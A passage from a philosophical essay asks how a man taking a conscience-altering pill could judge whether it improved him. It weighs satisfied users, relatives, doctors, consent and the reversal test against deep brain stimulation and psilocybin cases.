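### What satisfied users can tell us

Daniel could avoid experimenting on himself by asking people who already take the pill, but they may be judging by standards the pill gave them.

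Paul and Healy (2018), in *Transformative Treatments*, show that this problem affects even randomised experiments. Researchers normally assign people at random to a treatment or a placebo so that the two groups are alike on average, and any later difference can be attributed to the treatment. But a treatment that transforms people also changes what they care about. The treated group may then assess their lives using different preferences from the untreated group, without the data revealing it.

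In this invented example, people rate how well their lives are going from 0 to 10.

| Group | Rating people report | Rating by the standards they began with |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 5 | 5 |
| A pill that cures their insomnia | 8 | 8 |
| A pill that makes them stop minding broken promises | 8 | 4 |

Both pills raise reported satisfaction by three points. Randomisation shows that each pill caused its increase, but not whether it improved people's lives or replaced the standard they judge by. The last column would settle this, but researchers can't fill it in by asking treated people how they feel now. The argument also doesn't show that the promise pill failed, since the original standards may have been too harsh.

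Parenthood raises the same problem. In *Transformative experiences (2015)*, a discussion with the psychologist Paul Bloom, L. A. Paul says that forming an attachment to their child is what transforms first-time parents. In her view, this attachment changes their preferences in a distinctive way and depends partly on what the child is like.

Sunstein's test for nudges, whether people are better off "as judged by themselves", has this difficulty too. In a 2018 comment on the test, he distinguishes three situations. Some nudges help people get what they already wanted, as a satnav does. Others help them overcome a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they judge it. Sunstein accepts that the test may not settle which outcome to choose in those cases.

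So the test can help Daniel if he wants to phone his brother and a small dose lets him do it, because he can state that aim beforehand and later check whether he phoned. It can't help if the pill persuades him that phoning doesn't matter.

Users can still supply useful facts, such as "I haven't slept this well in years" or "I stopped visiting my father", which are more informative than "I'm glad I did it". Daniel should also ask people who have stopped taking the pill. If 100 people try it and the 30 who dislike it stop, a survey of current users will include only people who are pleased with it. Those who stopped are a biased sample too, because the people most troubled by the pill are the most likely to quit.

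### Relatives, doctors and the people he lets down

Other people's judgement has an advantage because Daniel's pill doesn't alter their consciences. They can also notice things he overlooks. For example, his wife hears how he talks about his brother, and his brother knows whether he turned up.

Outside judges may mistake unfamiliar behaviour for bad behaviour. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 works and found that families often see changes differently from patients. A patient may feel liberated from an illness while her family mourns traits they were used to.

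One patient, Ms. L, received stimulation for severe Tourette's syndrome. Fifteen weeks after the operation, she had far less urge to tic and had gone from shy to outgoing. Her relatives also noticed changes in her political and religious views, felt she was no longer herself, and asked for the device to be removed. She said she felt "really great" and preferred the person she had become.

Her own approval couldn't settle the question, but the doctors who discussed her case had other evidence. She showed none of the other psychiatric side effects associated with stimulating that part of the brain, and she still understood how she had changed. They thought it more likely that losing her tics had allowed her to be sociable than that the stimulation had changed her personality. That seems a reasonable explanation of her new confidence, but a weaker one of her new politics.

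Shaw and colleagues also report a dispute about how common such changes are. Critics say that ethicists keep citing the same few studies and mistake trouble readjusting to ordinary life for a change of personality. Only 2 of the 77 works reviewed contained quantitative data, so the review can't settle the dispute. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* discusses interviews with people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt more themselves, while others described behaviour that seemed alien to them.

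Doctors are less attached than relatives to how a patient used to be, and they can adjust the treatment and observe the effect. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after his operation, attacked hospital staff and his own family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that his aggression rose and fell with the strength of the deep brain stimulation. This was good evidence that the stimulation was the cause, and it didn't depend on his opinion of his own behaviour.

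But doctors see only part of a patient's life. A psychiatrist may ask Daniel how he is sleeping and record an excellent result without asking whether he keeps his promises. Some things are hidden from both doctors and relatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nomy Arpaly's example of a family who trust their own imagination so much that they don't believe a depressed relative's account of what depression is like. Daniel's family could make the same mistake about his guilt and tell him he was fine as he was.

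The people who suffer from Daniel's conduct can report harms that nobody else sees, but they have interests of their own. His brother benefits when Daniel feels too guilty to refuse him, so he might welcome the pill that strengthens guilt even if it left Daniel unable to sleep. Victims also can't complain about wrongs they never discover. If Daniel quietly keeps money his brother overpaid him, only his conscience could lead him to return it, and the drug has weakened his conscience.

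Bayes' rule applies to other people's objections just as it does to Daniel's own approval. Suppose Daniel's relatives would object to 80% of changes for the worse and 50% of changes for the better. If changes for the worse and for the better are equally likely, their objection raises the chance that he has changed for the worse from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. An objection from a colleague who would object to 70% of bad changes and 20% of good ones would raise it to about 78%. If the relatives and the colleague object independently, the chance rises to about 85%, but the colleague's objection adds no evidence if he is only repeating what Daniel's wife told him.

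To reduce the bias towards the familiar, Daniel could have a pharmacist supply the drug in some months and a placebo in others, while his brother records what Daniel does without knowing which is which. His brother might still prefer the Daniel he grew up with, but he couldn't judge him worse merely for being on the drug. This works only if each month's effects wear off before the next month begins.

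### What a patient can consent to

Someone has to agree to the first dose before any of this can happen. Jerotic says that people who join psilocybin research should know that the drug may reshape their sense of identity. If a woman is thinking of taking it for depression, her doctor can tell her what researchers have found about its effects on personality, and warn her that she might come to care less about her career or her church and be glad of the change. He can't tell her how likely that is, because studies of personality traits don't measure what people care about most.

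He also cannot tell her what her life will be worth to her afterwards. If she consents before taking the drug, she is poorly informed, but by the time she is well informed a month later, her consent is no longer independent of the drug.

Some writers reviewed by Shaw and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", in which doctors and patients keep discussing the treatment as the patient's condition and self-understanding change. This suits a slow-acting drug, because the patient can reconsider every week. Jerotic notes that antidepressants seem to change people gradually, which gives them time to adapt, whereas psilocybin acts at once. A patient who has taken psilocybin can't withdraw while the drug is acting.

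She should also know who will be with her. Streicher and colleagues mention concerns that psychedelics make people more suggestible and more vulnerable to abuse by therapists or charismatic leaders. If her therapist has strong views about marriage, she may adopt some of them and mistake them for her own discoveries. It would be sensible for the therapist to avoid such subjects during the session, and for her to postpone any decision about her marriage.

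It would help her to prepare in writing, since Shaw and colleagues report that many patients who received brain stimulation remembered little of the key information given to them before they consented. She could write down what she values, which changes she would welcome and which should prompt a review, and leave a copy with a friend. The document wouldn't bind her, and she might later have good reasons to disagree with it, but she would have to address what she actually wrote instead of relying on a convenient memory of it.

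Her consent covers only risks to herself. Daniel can agree to become less reliable, but his brother, who will be waiting beside the wardrobe, hasn't agreed to that change.

### The reversal test

Outside judges and worried patients may both favour the present level of guilt simply because it is the present one. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which was mainly about enhancing intelligence. Under their test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower a trait should explain why the present level is best. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect a bias towards the status quo.

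Suppose Daniel's father thinks that less guilt would make Daniel worse, but that more wouldn't make him better because the boy barely sleeps as it is. He then has to explain how Daniel ended up with exactly the right amount. People differ greatly in how guilty they feel, so if one level were best for everyone, most people wouldn't have it.

He could reply that evolution or a good upbringing has tuned Daniel's conscience. Bostrom and Ord answer the evolutionary version of this reply by arguing that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce in conditions unlike ours, which may not be the traits we have reason to want. The appeal to upbringing is more plausible, since parents do try to make their children considerate. But Daniel's father would have to show that he had succeeded, and a feuding father could make the same claim about his son's readiness to take revenge.

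He could also point to the disruption and risk of changing. Reducing guilt is riskier than increasing it, because a man is less likely to notice that he has too little guilt than that he has too much. This is a good reason for small doses and long pauses between them. It doesn't show that his present level of guilt is best, and it would be a weaker reason if a well-tested drug wore off reliably.

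Jacob Nebel defends a more principled preference for the status quo in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). If Cohen is right that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, preferring what we have needn't be a mistake. Daniel's father could say he loves the son he has and doesn't want a slightly better one. This reason explains his reluctance well but gives less support to keeping a trait that is ruining Daniel's health.

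His best reply is that a person can feel too much guilt about one thing and too little about another. Daniel may need less guilt about the concert and more warning before he breaks another promise. Either raising or lowering all his guilt could then make him worse, even though his present conscience is far from perfect.

The test also works if Daniel answers it twice. Suppose his guilt level is 8 in February, and he says that both more and less would be bad. In March his level is 3, and he says the same about 3. If nothing else has changed, he can't be right both times. He has learned that he tends to approve of whatever level he has, but he hasn't learned which level is better.

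Bostrom and Ord add a second version of their reversal test for people who say they are reluctant because change is disruptive. In this version, a chemical in the water lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment exactly makes up for the loss. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than before unless they do something to prevent it. If they wouldn't prevent it, their earlier objection to becoming cleverer looks like bias. The argument is weaker for guilt, since people whose guilt had risen in this way might refuse to lower it because they now felt guilty about wanting to.

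### Which checks catch which failures

The table compares the checks for someone in Daniel's position, starting with the most useful.

| Check | Shows him what the new life is like | Catches changes he misses | Independent of the drug | Can expose a conscience that was bad before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, judged after stopping | Yes | Yes, with good records | If the effects wear off | Rarely |
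| People his conduct affects | No | Yes, unless he hides what he does | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors | Partly | Mostly symptoms | Yes | Sometimes |
| Relatives | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Reversal test | No | No | Only if he answers beforehand | Sometimes |
| Consent beforehand | No | No | Yes | No |
| Satisfied users | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Trials and the people Daniel affects belong at the top because each makes up for the other's weakness. Daniel can learn from a trial how it feels to live without guilt, which his brother can't tell him, and his brother can point out that Daniel was unreliable long before he took anything. Doctors rank above relatives because they can vary the dose, but the order might be reversed for a change that shows mainly at home. Consent ranks near the bottom as a check on whether a change is good, but it is still necessary because nobody should alter Daniel's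 conscience without asking him.

If Daniel's whole town takes the drug, most of these checks fail together. His wife, doctor and brother can no longer serve as outside judges, because the drug has changed their consciences in the same way. Someone could still count broken promises and injuries, such as his brother's bad back, but people would be less troubled by the totals. Satisfied users would be easy to find and would all agree. In a reversal test, the townspeople would have to defend their new level of guilt with their new consciences.

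Daniel could still stop taking the drug on his own, and he might be appalled by what he saw. But the people around him would no longer expect anyone to keep a promise, and they might take his distress for an illness. When a technology that everyone relies on changes people's values, one person may not be able to stop using it.

The town could keep some of its checks by introducing the drug one district at a time, with a break for everyone before it spread further. People in the districts still waiting could then say how their neighbours had started to treat them. Some of their complaints would be like those of Ms. L's family, so the town would need to ask what the neighbours had done, not just whether they seemed different.
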